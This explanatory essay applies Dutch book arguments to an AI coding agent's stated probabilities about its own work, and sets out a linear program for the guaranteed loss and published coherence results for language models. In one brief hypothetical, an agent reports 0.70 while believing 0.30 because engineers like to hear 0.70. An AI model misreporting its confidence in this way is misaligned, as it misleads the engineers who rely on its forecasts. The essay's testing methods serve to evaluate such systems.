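# Testing an AI system's probabilities about its own actions and results with Dutch books

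## Dutch books, betting prices and an agent that can affect the result

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose the bettor money whatever happens, even though each bet is acceptable at prices the bettor has named. In the late 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently used the possibility of a Dutch book to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. Nobody is sure where the name comes from. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek mentions a story about canny Dutch merchants and actuaries of the seventeenth century, which he finds rather speculative, and traces the phrase in print to 1955.

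Ramsey and de Finetti were thinking of people, but when an AI system answers questions with probabilities, anyone can check those probabilities for a Dutch book too. The result is harder to interpret when the questions are about the system's own work.

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, has to move a company's database to a new server. At noon an engineer asks how likely it is to finish by 6 pm (event F), and it answers 0.70. This is its stated probability for F, whether or not the system has beliefs. A credence is an actual degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, and the agent may or may not have one that matches its answer.

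### Why Ramsey and de Finetti turned to bets

A bet on F is a contract with a price C and a stake S. The buyer pays C, collects S if F happens, and otherwise gets nothing. With a stake of 100 dollars and a price of 70, the buyer gains S − C = 30 dollars if the agent finishes in time and loses 70 if it doesn't. At a probability of 0.70, the expected gain is 0.70 × 30 − 0.30 × 70 = 0. Someone with that credence who cares only about expected money would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet. The betting rate is the ratio C/S at which they are indifferent, here 0.70. Selling the bet for 70 dollars is equivalent to buying a 100-dollar bet against F for 30, since either way the trader loses 30 dollars if F happens and gains 70 if it doesn't.

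Ramsey wanted a way to measure belief, and Donald Gillies retraces his reasoning in the textbook chapter *The subjective theory*. No instrument can measure a degree of belief directly, and introspection doesn't work either, because the beliefs people hold most firmly come with hardly any feeling. A person cutting a slice of bread, for example, doesn't feel a strong conviction that it will nourish him. Ramsey therefore took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far someone is prepared to act on it, and a bet is an action that conveniently comes with numbers. In his view, people bet all the time, since anyone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

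In Gillies's version of the procedure, a psychologist asks a subject to name a rate, and only then chooses the size of the stake and which side of the bet the subject must take. The psychologist waits because a subject who knew he would be buying would name a rate below his real opinion, and one who knew he would be selling would name a rate above it. If he doesn't know which side he will take, he does best to name the rate he believes in. The stakes also have to be small relative to his wealth, though large enough to make him think.

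Ramsey soon made his account of probability less dependent on psychology. His 1929 postscript in *Probability and Partial Belief* replaces the earlier reading with one in which the laws of probability are a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. This reading suits a software agent fairly well because it requires a pattern in choices and makes no claim about feelings of conviction.

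### The theorem and its converse

Under the probability axioms, no event has a probability below 0, and an event that must happen has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Dutch book theorem states that if an agent's betting rates break any of these axioms, some set of bets at those rates loses the agent money in every possible case.

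The bets that exploit violations of the first two axioms are simple. An agent with a negative rate for an event will pay a bookmaker to take a bet that can only cost the agent more money. An agent with a rate of 0.90 for an event that must happen will sell a contract for 90 cents that must pay out a dollar.

The third axiom, additivity, concerns events that cannot both happen. F divides into two such events: E, the agent finishes by 3 pm, and L, it finishes after 3 pm but by 6 pm. Let the agent's betting rates for E, L and F be *e*, *l* and *f*, and let every stake be one dollar. Additivity requires that *f* = *e* + *l*. Suppose *f* is greater than *e* + *l*. The bookmaker sells the agent a bet on F for *f* and buys from it a bet on E for *e* and a bet on L for *l*, so the agent pays *f* − (*e* + *l*) more than it receives. The agent cannot win this back. If E or L occurs, it collects a dollar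 on F and pays a dollar on whichever event occurred; if neither occurs, no more money changes hands. If *f* is less than *e* + *l*, the bookmaker reverses every trade, and the agent loses (*e* + *l*) − *f*.

Suppose the agent, besides its 0.70 for F, has said 0.40 for E and 0.20 for L. With stakes of 100 dollars its account looks like this:

| What happens | Bet on F, bought for 70 | Bet on E, sold for 40 | Bet on L, sold for 20 | Total |
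|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes by 3 pm | +30 | −60 | +20 | −10 |
| Finishes between 3 and 6 pm | +30 | +40 | −80 | −10 |
| Does not finish by 6 pm | −70 | +40 | +20 | −10 |

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the opposite case, in which a person assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 to the parts and 0.5 to the whole. He in effect buys a bet for 60 pence and sells it for 50, again losing 10 pence.

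This argument would not support the axioms if agents that obeyed them were just as exposed to a sure loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if betting rates obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those rates loses in every case. If the rates come from a probability distribution, each bet bought or sold at its rate has an expected value of zero under that distribution. Expected values add, so any package of such bets also has an expected value of zero. A package that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so no such package exists. If the agent had said 0.45 for E and 0.25 for L, its three numbers would fit a distribution that leaves 0.30 for missing the deadline, and the bookmaker could not guarantee a profit.

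Stated probabilities are coherent when at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them, or equivalently, when no Dutch book exists against them as betting prices.

Whether this shows that incoherence is irrational depends on further premises. Hájek sets out the argument in four steps: an agent's credences match its betting prices; prices that break the probability axioms allow a Dutch book; an agent whose prices allow a Dutch book is open to losing money whatever happens; and being open to such a loss is irrational. Only the second step is mathematical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the "sure" loss is sure only if somebody places and settles the bets. An agent that declines to gamble loses nothing, and a generous bookmaker could reverse all the trades and give the incoherent agent a sure profit. Bets that are acceptable separately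 may also be unacceptable together. For example, a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but sensibly refuse to take both.

Many philosophers therefore now treat the lost money as a symptom of a fault rather than the fault itself. Ramsey wrote that a person who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on the form in which the options came, "which would be absurd". In the table, a bet on F and a pair of bets on E and L are the same prospect under two descriptions, and the agent values it at 70 dollars under one and 60 under the other. On this reading, the coding agent doesn't have to bet real money. The engineer can calculate the guaranteed loss from the agent's prices with a short computation, and the loss shows that the prices are inconsistent with one another.

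### Coherence, calibration and sincerity

A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate, because coherence concerns only how the probabilities in a set fit together. Almost any single number between 0 and 1 can belong to a coherent set. For example, an agent that assigns 0.01 to F and 0.99 to missing the deadline is coherent, and so is an agent that assigns 0.99 to F and 0.01 to missing it. No Dutch book exists against either agent, though at most one of them can have a good idea of how the afternoon will go.

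An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it is calibrated at 0.70 if it finishes on time in about 70 of every hundred jobs to which it gives that probability. One afternoon of jobs is too few to show whether it is calibrated. De Finetti used to have his students set betting rates on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. According to Gillies, the porter was nearly always the most successful, because he knew more about football than anyone else. A search for Dutch books would not have shown that he was the best forecaster, because it only tests whether a person's betting rates are consistent with each other.

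Calibration also doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose the agent gives F a probability of 0.70 on every job. On half the jobs it gives E 0.40 and L 0.20, and on the other half it gives them 0.50 and 0.30. If E and L happen as often as it says in each half, it finishes on time in 60 per cent of the first half and 80 per cent of the second, or 70 per cent overall, so all its probabilities are calibrated. But a bookmaker using bets that pay a hundred dollars could take ten dollars from it on every job. In the first half the bookmaker would sell it the bet on F and buy the bets on E and L, and in the second half do the reverse.

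A stated probability is sincere if it expresses what the agent believes. An agent with a credence of 0.30 in F might have learned in training that engineers like to hear 0.70, and it can build a complete and coherent set of answers around the false figure. Gillies's precaution of hiding the side of the bet is meant to prevent such misreporting, but it works only on a subject who wants the winnings. A language model that prints "0.70" in reply to a question usually has nothing to win or lose. The system may also have no credence to express or misreport, in which case the question of sincerity hardly arises, but its answers can still be tested for coherence.

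A sincere and sensible answer can still be strictly incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who must assign a probability to a statement that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, with no idea which. A probability of 1/2 seems to reflect the evidence fairly, but the axioms allow only 1 or 0. Coding agents face this problem constantly, because whether a given program returns a given output on a given input is a question of logic, machine faults aside. A tester who marked down every answer short of certainty on such questions would be penalizing agents for sincerely reporting their uncertainty.

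### The assumption about betting, and what the agent controls

So far we have used 0.70 as the price of a bet on F without considering whether the bet might alter F. People who present the argument usually assume that it does not. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) spell out this assumption in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. Someone offered a bet on an event A should consider how likely A would be if she made the bet, given that she has the chance to make it. This probability equals her plain credence in A only if she learns nothing about A from having the chance to bet and making the bet has no effect on A.

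Either condition can fail. If an engineer suddenly offers the agent good odds on F, he may know that the old server shuts down at five, so the offer is evidence even though it has no effect on the server. The other condition fails when the bet itself affects the result. A person may be fairly confident of falling asleep tonight but much less confident of falling asleep if he has bet money on it. Schwarz is confident that he will buy no bets today, but he would be foolish to pay even ten pence for a bet that pays one pound if he buys none, because buying it would make him lose. Ramsey saw the general difficulty in 1926 and compared it to measuring an electric field by bringing in a charge, which shifts the distribution one set out to measure.

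Schwarz calls a proposition stable if the agent's credence in it is independent of any bets the agent might buy or sell, and suggests that unstable propositions form a small and special class. That seems right for most people, but when engineers question a coding agent all day about its own jobs, most of the propositions they ask about are unstable.

The questions the engineer might ask at noon differ widely in how much the agent can affect the result. A controlled event is one whose chance the agent can change, wholly or in part, by what it does. An option is an action the agent is currently deciding whether to take.

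| Event | What the agent can do about it | What holding a bet on it could change |
|---|---|---|
| It rains at the data centre before 6 pm | Nothing | Nothing, though the offer may carry information |
| A colleague approves the move by 3 pm | Send a reminder or a clearer summary; the colleague decides | How hard the agent presses |
| At 5 pm the agent runs a full check of the copied data | Decide, but later and knowing more | The reasons it will have at 5 pm |
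| The agent starts copying the largest table now | Decide; this is an option | The decision it is in the middle of making |
| The agent finishes by 6 pm (F) | Choose its method and effort; the network and the old server do the rest | Method and effort, and through them the chance of success |

F is the awkward one, and also the one engineers most want to know about. Suppose the full check at 5 pm is slow, so that the agent has a 0.50 chance of finishing on time if it runs the check and a 0.90 chance if it skips it, and that at noon it is equally likely to do either. The probability of F is then 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70, the number the agent gave. Its forecast about the database therefore depends on a forecast about its own conduct. If the agent had bought a bet on F, it would have a reason to skip the check, and the chance of F would no longer be 0.70.

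Schwarz defends the Dutch book argument in such cases by arguing that requirements of consistency should not depend on subject matter, so if credences about stable propositions must obey the axioms, all credences must. Hájek is warier of setting difficult cases aside. He considers packages in which placing one bet changes the odds on another, and objects that if only packages without such interference count as Dutch books, the theorem becomes false, because an agent's only violations might occur where there is interference. Schwarz's premise, if accepted, answers this objection. But no bet establishes the premise, and the argument would depend almost entirely on it in the case of the coding agent.

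If the agent has actually traded at 70, 40 and 20, it loses ten in every row of the first table, even if it can choose which row occurs. Its control over the result instead casts doubt on an earlier step, the inference from the probability it states to the price at which it ought to trade. We therefore need to ask which coherence requirements still hold when making a bet can change the chance of the event.

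## Building the test and computing the guaranteed loss

One coherence requirement holds however much the agent controls the result. If the agent posts several probabilities together as prices and accepts every trade at those prices, they must be consistent with one another. An engineer can check this with a few questions and a small calculation.

### Asking linked questions

The engineer needs to ask about logically related events, because probabilities for unrelated events cannot be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the company has a set of tests for the copied data. The engineer asks the agent for the probabilities of four events, and it answers 0.70 for finishing by 6 pm, 0.45 for not finishing by 6 pm, 0.50 for finishing by then with the tests passing, and 0.30 for finishing by then with the tests failing.

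The next step is to list every possible outcome, in just enough detail to answer each question. Here there are three: finished with tests passing, finished with tests failing, and not finished. If the agent could finish the move without running the tests, that would be a fourth outcome, and bets on the other three would all lose. This outcome is easy to overlook when the agent decides whether to run the tests. The engineer can avoid the problem by counting anything other than a pass as a failure.

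Each question should go to a separate session with no access to the other questions or answers, so that the model can't choose a number to fit its earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did this in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to mimic the way questions arrive from different users.

A fresh session has no information about this database, however, so the engineer has to copy the agent's working context at noon, including its files and its reasoning so far, and put one question to each copy. If each copy instead reasoned about the afternoon afresh, one might decide to run the slow full check and another to skip it, and these different plans could make their answers conflict. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, and then asked for a probability several times after each passage.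 Typically, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the passages.

### The linear program

The engineer now has a stated probability *pᵢ* for each event *i*, and can write down a table *M* in which *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't.

| Event | Stated probability | Finished, tests pass | Finished, tests fail | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
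| Finished | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not finished | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finished, tests pass | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finished, tests fail | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A bookmaker chooses a stake *bᵢ* for each event. If *bᵢ* is positive, the bookmaker pays the agent *bᵢpᵢ* for a bet that returns *bᵢ* if the event happens. If it is negative, the bookmaker sells the agent a bet of that size. Either way, the bookmaker's gain on event *i* in outcome *j* is *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*). Adding these gains over all the events gives the bookmaker's total for that outcome, and the smallest of the totals is what the bookmaker can be sure of. The guaranteed loss is the largest sum a bookmaker can make sure of in this way:

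max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*) ], with Σᵢ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1

The condition at the end limits the total stake to one unit. Without it, a bookmaker with any guaranteed win could double that win by doubling every stake.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard software solves it. In the usual form, the program maximises *t*, the amount the bookmaker is sure of, under the constraint that the total for every outcome is at least *t*. Each stake is an amount bought minus an amount sold. Neither amount can be negative, and these amounts must add up to no more than 1.

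In the example, exactly one of the last three events in the table must happen. One-dollar bets on all three cost 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 1.25 dollars at the agent's prices and pay back exactly one dollar. The bookmaker therefore sells the agent all three bets, with a third of the total stake on each, and gains 0.25/3, or about 0.083, whatever happens. The other contradictions in the agent's answers give smaller guaranteed gains. The probabilities of finishing and not finishing add up to 1.15, which gives a gain of 0.15/2 = 0.075. The probabilities of the two ways of finishing add up to 0.80, but the agent gives finishing a probability of only 0.70, which gives a gain of 0.10/3, or about 0.033.

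No mixture of the four bets can guarantee the bookmaker more than 0.083, and the reason shows that the guaranteed loss also measures how far the agent's probabilities are from coherent ones. Each of the agent's four answers is within 0.083 of a coherent set of probabilities: 0.633 for finishing, 0.367 for not finishing, 0.417 for finishing with the tests passing and 0.217 for finishing with them failing. With a total stake of 1, changing every price by at most 0.083 changes the bookmaker's gain by at most 0.083. If the bookmaker could be sure of more than that at the agent's prices, they would still be sure of a profit at the coherent ones, which the converse of the Dutch book theorem rules out.

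In general, the guaranteed loss equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured as the largest gap on any single event. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of this known result. The bookmaker's worst case is the same whether an opponent picks a single outcome or a probability distribution over outcomes, because an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. By the minimax theorem, it also stays the same if the opponent picks the distribution first and the bookmaker responds. The bookmaker's best response is to put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under that distribution, so the opponent picks the distribution that makes this largest gap as small as possible.

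A computer can easily handle four questions and three outcomes, but with many questions the list of outcomes can become enormous, since each logically independent question doubles it. Dragonevskiy points out that deciding whether a large set of logically linked probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. A tester can still check small groups of questions, which misses only the contradictions that appear in larger groups. Adding a question never lowers the guaranteed loss, so comparisons between agents are fair only if both get the same questions.

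### Why control does not rescue the agent

Suppose the bookmaker sells the coding agent a 100-dollar bet on each of the three outcomes at its own prices.

| What happens | Bet on not finishing, bought for 45 | Bet on tests passing, bought for 50 | Bet on tests failing, bought for 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, tests pass | −45 | +50 | −30 | −25 |
| Finished, tests fail | −45 | −50 | +70 | −25 |
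| Not finished | +55 | −50 | −30 | −25 |

The agent loses 25 dollars on stakes of 300 dollars, or 0.083 dollars per dollar staked. As in the earlier example, it cannot avoid a loss by choosing the row.

In other Dutch books, the size of the loss depends on the outcome. Suppose the agent gives 0.60 to finishing by 3 pm and only 0.50 to finishing by 6 pm. The first probability can't be higher than the second, because finishing by 3 pm is one way of finishing by 6 pm. A bookmaker sells the agent a 100-dollar bet on the earlier deadline for 60 dollars and buys from it a 100-dollar bet on the later one for 50. The agent loses 110 dollars if it finishes between the two deadlines, and 10 dollars if it finishes earlier or not at all. An agent in control of its work would avoid the 110-dollar loss, but it would still lose 10 dollars.

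The linear program already allows for this kind of steering. It uses the bookmaker's minimum winnings across all outcomes, which is what he would win if the agent studied the bets and then brought about the outcome that was best for it. The calculation doesn't assume how likely any outcome is, so the result holds even if the bets change those likelihoods.

The loss is guaranteed only if every bet stands. When bets are offered one after another, an agent that can withdraw its other prices after the first trade may escape the loss.

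### How language models have scored

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to forecasts of stock returns. They showed a model the previous 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. The study covered 15 models and 100 stock-days (one stock on one day) and collected 365,100 answers. The models could not influence any of these events, so control did not complicate the test of coherence.

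The average guaranteed loss ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The coding agent's 0.083 would fall well inside that range. Even GPT-OSS-120B had a guaranteed loss of at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (counted as 1 or 0). The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so coherence is a useful hint about accuracy on these questions. But we can't conclude from 15 models answering one kind of question that the two go together elsewhere.

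Questions that linked two stocks or two days raised the loss. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about the joint behaviour of two stocks, the average loss rose by 0.0024, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's entire loss on the basic questions. Some increase was likely, since adding questions can't lower the loss. They therefore compared sets of equal size, in which the events in the questions about pairs either did or did not add up exactly to one of the simpler events. The sets that did add up still had higher losses, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. Part of this difference may arise because each extra equation gives the answers another chance to be inconsistent. But the events engineers care about, such as finishing with the tests passing, are linked in this way.

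Irrelevant remarks reduced coherence more. The researchers inserted a short note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes they tried made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, some by a factor of about ten. The two with the largest effect were an expression of optimism about the stock and an admitted amateur's hunch that the probability was around 70 per cent. Even if optimism counts as weak evidence about a stock, it should move all the probabilities together and leave them coherent. An engineer testing an agent should at least keep the surrounding text identical from one question to the next.

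*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) reports simpler tests on questions about public events. Extensionality requires two descriptions of the same event to get the same probability. Monotonicity requires that if one event implies another, the first never gets a higher probability than the second. Normalisation requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. The table shows pairs of answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate chats, with the guaranteed loss from each pair.

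| Requirement | Pair of events | Answers | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensionality | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027; a death toll reaching four figures | 3%, 10% | 0.035 |
| Monotonicity | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026; at least 75% | 60%, 80% | 0.10 |
| Normalisation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it does not | 35%, 88% | 0.115 |

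Filbry and colleagues only counted violations, because a bookmaker can make any sure profit as large as he likes by raising the stakes. Limiting the total stake solves that problem. A count also hides the size of a violation, since it treats a pair of probabilities that adds up to 1.01 the same as one that adds up to 1.23. Across separate chats, almost every combination of model and requirement had a violation rate above 50 per cent. When they asked the same questions within one dialogue, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma-4-31B. With ten scenarios for each requirement, the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is large.

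Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern. When they put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, its loss fell almost to zero. So these models can make probabilities add up when they are given the questions together, but often don't when they are given them one at a time. Asking everything at once mostly tests the agent's arithmetic, while asking in separate sessions tests whether the probability someone gets depends on which question they asked.

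### Rounding and noise

An agent that rounds its answers will usually break the axioms slightly, which is harmless. Because the guaranteed loss can be read as a distance from coherence, we can calculate how much of it rounding could explain. Rounding to four decimal places moves each number by at most 0.00005, so it can't move a coherent set further than that from coherence. Andrews and Sarkar used this bound, and even GPT-OSS-120B's average was about 40 times larger. For answers in whole percentages, the bound is 0.005. The coding agent's four answers are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests coarser rounding, but that would explain at most 0.025 of its 0.083 loss.

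Random variation between answers is harder to handle. Suppose an agent says 0.65 or 0.75 for finishing, equally often, and independently says 0.25 or 0.35 for not finishing. Its average answers are 0.70 and 0.30, which are coherent. But a single pair of answers adds up to 0.90 a quarter of the time and to 1.10 another quarter. The guaranteed loss is 0.05 in each case, so the average loss over many runs is 0.025. The bookmaker can profit from variation in either direction, so the two don't cancel out.

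Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured how much of the incoherence came from noise of this kind. They studied Jev, a model that answers declared questions with a probability instead of text. For 160 items, each with three possible labels, they asked how likely it was that a given label applied and how likely that it did not. The two numbers missed adding up to 1 by 0.064 on average. The researchers also asked every question twice. If *s* and *n* are the answers to the positive and negative questions, and the bracketed numbers mark the first and second time of asking, the noise floor is the average of

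|(*s*(1) − *s*(2)) + (*n*(1) − *n*(2))| / √2

This estimates how far a coherent system with the same random variation would miss. It divides by √2 because the difference between two noisy readings varies √2 times as much as a single reading. Jev's misses were about five times its noise floor, so they were mostly systematic. For example, its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

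Li and colleagues also show that the method of reading off the probability has to be fixed in advance. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the average miss was 0.293 when they used the model's internal probability of answering "yes" and 0.122 when they had it write down a probability. The written number is the right one for the engineer's purposes because the people relying on the agent will see it.

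Averaging repeated answers before running the linear program removes some of the noise and can never make the average loss larger. It helped little with GPT-OSS-120B, because 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five rounds of questions. Averaging is appropriate if the agent's users also average, as a company would if it always asked ten times and took the mean. If people ask once and act on the reply, the loss should be calculated from single answers, because the noise affects the reply they use.

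### Treating numbers as prices or letting the model bet

So far the bookmaker has traded at the agent's stated probabilities without asking whether the agent would accept the bets. The alternative is to offer the agent bets and see which ones it takes. This seems closer to what Ramsey had in mind. The choice of method would make little difference if models bet in line with the probabilities they state, but older models often did not.

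Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told the models the market's probability and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against it more often than not. Seeing the market's number could reasonably have moved a model's opinion towards it, which would explain cautious bets but not bets on the opposite side. The models weren't betting at random either, since their bets were fairly consistent with one another. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising expected money to maximising its expected logarithm, which favours smaller bets, the directions of each model's bets in the two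 settings had a correlation of about 85 to 90 per cent.

Newer models do better. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They collected 16 answers on each case, some probabilities and some decisions, including bets. They then inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from some of the answers and tried to predict the others from it. This worked well in the most capable models, and the model's written probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power.

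That result mainly concerns how models rank events, since a model could bet more readily on likelier events and still use the wrong cut-off. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared three instructions that should lead to the same choice. One told the model to act if the probability was above one third. Another told it to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. When the choice came as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act. These differences were mostly gone in the strongest models. The researchers note that reluctance to bet might be ordinary risk aversion, which would not be a mistake.

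Models can also choose how much to stake. In a small pilot, Todasco (2025, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*) let three models bet an imaginary currency on whether other models had answered mathematics questions correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right 168 times out of 170, while bets of 1,000 coins or less were right about 74 per cent of the time, so the size of a stake carried information about confidence. It didn't provide a betting rate, because every bet was at even odds. The models were also betting on other models' answers rather than their own.

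Treating the model's stated probabilities as prices is the better choice for the coherence test because it examines the probabilities people will use. It also doesn't depend on whether imaginary coins motivate the model or on its attitude to risk. Letting the agent choose its own bets would be a useful separate test of whether its stated probabilities guide its decisions, but bets about its own work may also give it an incentive to work differently.

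### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

Someone might accept the arithmetic but deny that it reveals a fault. They could object that only believers need coherent probabilities, and that a language model answering in separate sessions may have no beliefs, or may not count as a single believer.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that incoherence across sessions is built into systems that predict the next word. Such a system chooses the answer most likely to follow the question, which is different from weighing the possibilities. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model divides its expectations among three views.

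| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. The model's most likely answers are 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, both from the first view. For "A or B", its most likely answer is 30 per cent, because the second and third views both give that figure and their combined weight is greater than the first's. At these prices the model would buy 100-dollar bets on A and B for 70 dollars in total, sell a 100-dollar bet on "A or B" for 30 dollars, and lose 40 dollars whatever happened. A person with the same three views would take their weighted average and answer 21, 25 and 46 per cent, which is coherent.

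Goldstein thinks this casts doubt on whether language models have beliefs and desires, since most accounts of belief require a fair amount of coherence. He sees no such obstacle within a single conversation, where the model can take its earlier answers into account, and he considers the idea that each conversation creates its own agent. If so, a Dutch book across sessions would resemble one against two people who disagree, where a bookmaker can profit from both together even though neither has made a mistake.

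The argument shows less than its title suggests. If the model always gives the most likely answer, the example works only if every view has a weight below one half. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could also calculate the weighted average. The unavoidable incoherence may be tiny in practice, since GPT-OSS-120B's average loss was only 0.002 in separate sessions. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that strong models' answers are orderly enough for a single degree of belief to predict many of them, at least in simple decisions.

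In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that the standards of rationality apply to some language models but not others. They call a model trained only to continue text arational rather than irrational, because those standards don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Such a model is trained to reproduce its training data, which is full of contradictions, so a good copy will contain them too. A model further trained to be truthful is different, because it aims at truth and incoherence gets in the way of that aim. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better Brier score in every possible outcome.

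For example, if the engineer replaces the coding agent's answers of 0.70, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.30 with 0.66, 0.34, 0.43 and 0.23, the sum of the four squared errors falls by 0.0235 whichever of the three outcomes the agent brings about. These are the nearest coherent numbers by squared distance, so they differ a little from the earlier set. The argument of Hofweber and colleagues does not apply to raw text predictors, but few people would ask one to forecast its own work. Developers train the agents that companies use beyond copying text, although only part of that further training is for truthfulness.

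The objection can also be put in terms of context, since different contexts can justify different answers. Dragonevskiy imagines training data by two authors with different styles, one of whom always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. Style is then evidence about who is writing. A perfect text predictor might give the claim 0.70 in one style and 0.30 in the other, and a trader could buy at the lower price, sell at the higher and keep 40 cents on every one-dollar contract, even though the predictor has made no error about its data. But a person who asks a question chooses the wording freely, and the wording doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Likewise, an engineer's choice between "finish" and "not finish" doesn't affect the speed of the old server.

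The agent's inconsistent probabilities harm the people who use them, whether or not the agent has beliefs. Suppose a standby engineer costs the company 400 dollars, and missing the deadline without one costs 1,000. Booking the engineer is worthwhile if the chance of missing the deadline is above 0.40. If a manager asks how likely the agent is to miss the deadline, it answers 0.45, and the manager books the engineer. If the manager asks instead how likely it is to finish on time, it answers 0.70, which implies a 0.30 chance of missing, and the manager doesn't book. The database, the server and the agent are the same in both cases, so a manager who wants to save the 400 dollars can do so by asking about finishing. A company that always asks the question the same way avoids this harm, though the probability it gets may still be wrong.

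## Why a betting price stops showing a probability when the agent controls the event

An engineer who distrusts an agent's stated probabilities might try to infer its real ones from the bets it accepts, as Ramsey did with people. This works fairly well for events the agent doesn't control, such as rain at the data centre, but not for the agent's own actions and their results. The price the agent will pay for a bet on those depends on what it would do once it held the bet.

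Philosophers worked out the details while debating whether someone who is still choosing between actions can have probabilities for them. Their findings about prices matter to a tester whatever the answer.

### Spohn's argument from the net gain

Suppose the coding agent has to decide at noon whether to copy the largest table first or the small ones first. Starting with the small ones is worth 4 dollars more to it. Someone now offers it a bet that pays if it starts with the largest table.

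The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1977) wrote that in a case like this, a person's readiness to bet "does not depend on the betting odds, but only on his gain". If the agent buys the bet and starts with the largest table, it gets the value of starting that way plus the net gain, which is the stake minus the price. This is its best choice if the net gain is more than 4 dollars. If the net gain is less, the agent does best to refuse the bet and start with the small tables.

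*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) illustrates this with the first two bets below. The other two follow from the same rule.

| Price | Stake | Price ÷ stake | Net gain | Does the agent buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | No |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 0.995 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | No |

No betting rate could produce these choices, because the agent accepts one of two bets with the same ratio and refuses the other. It also refuses a bet at 0.25 but accepts one at 0.995. Spohn concluded that people have no betting rates for the actions they are choosing between.

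Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes an agent that has bet on starting with the largest table is certain it will do so. An agent can buy a bet without deciding to act, and it might have complete control over which table it copies and still be unsure what it will decide. The assumption would hold if the agent were certain of its own rationality, but then, if it could also work out which action was better, it would already know what it was going to do. Rabinowicz doubts that Spohn meant to assume that.

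A little algebra shows how much the doubt matters. Let *q* be the probability that the agent starts with the largest table if it has bet on doing so. Otherwise it starts with the small tables, which are worth 4 dollars more, and loses the price of the bet. Buying is worthwhile if

*q*(*S* − *C*) + (1 − *q*)(4 − *C*) > 4, or more simply *q* > *C*/(*S* − 4).

*q* must be above 10/11, or about 0.91, for the 10-dollar bet and above 0.999 for the 1,000-dollar bet. So the price matters again as soon as there is any doubt, and Spohn's claim that only the gain counts is too strong.

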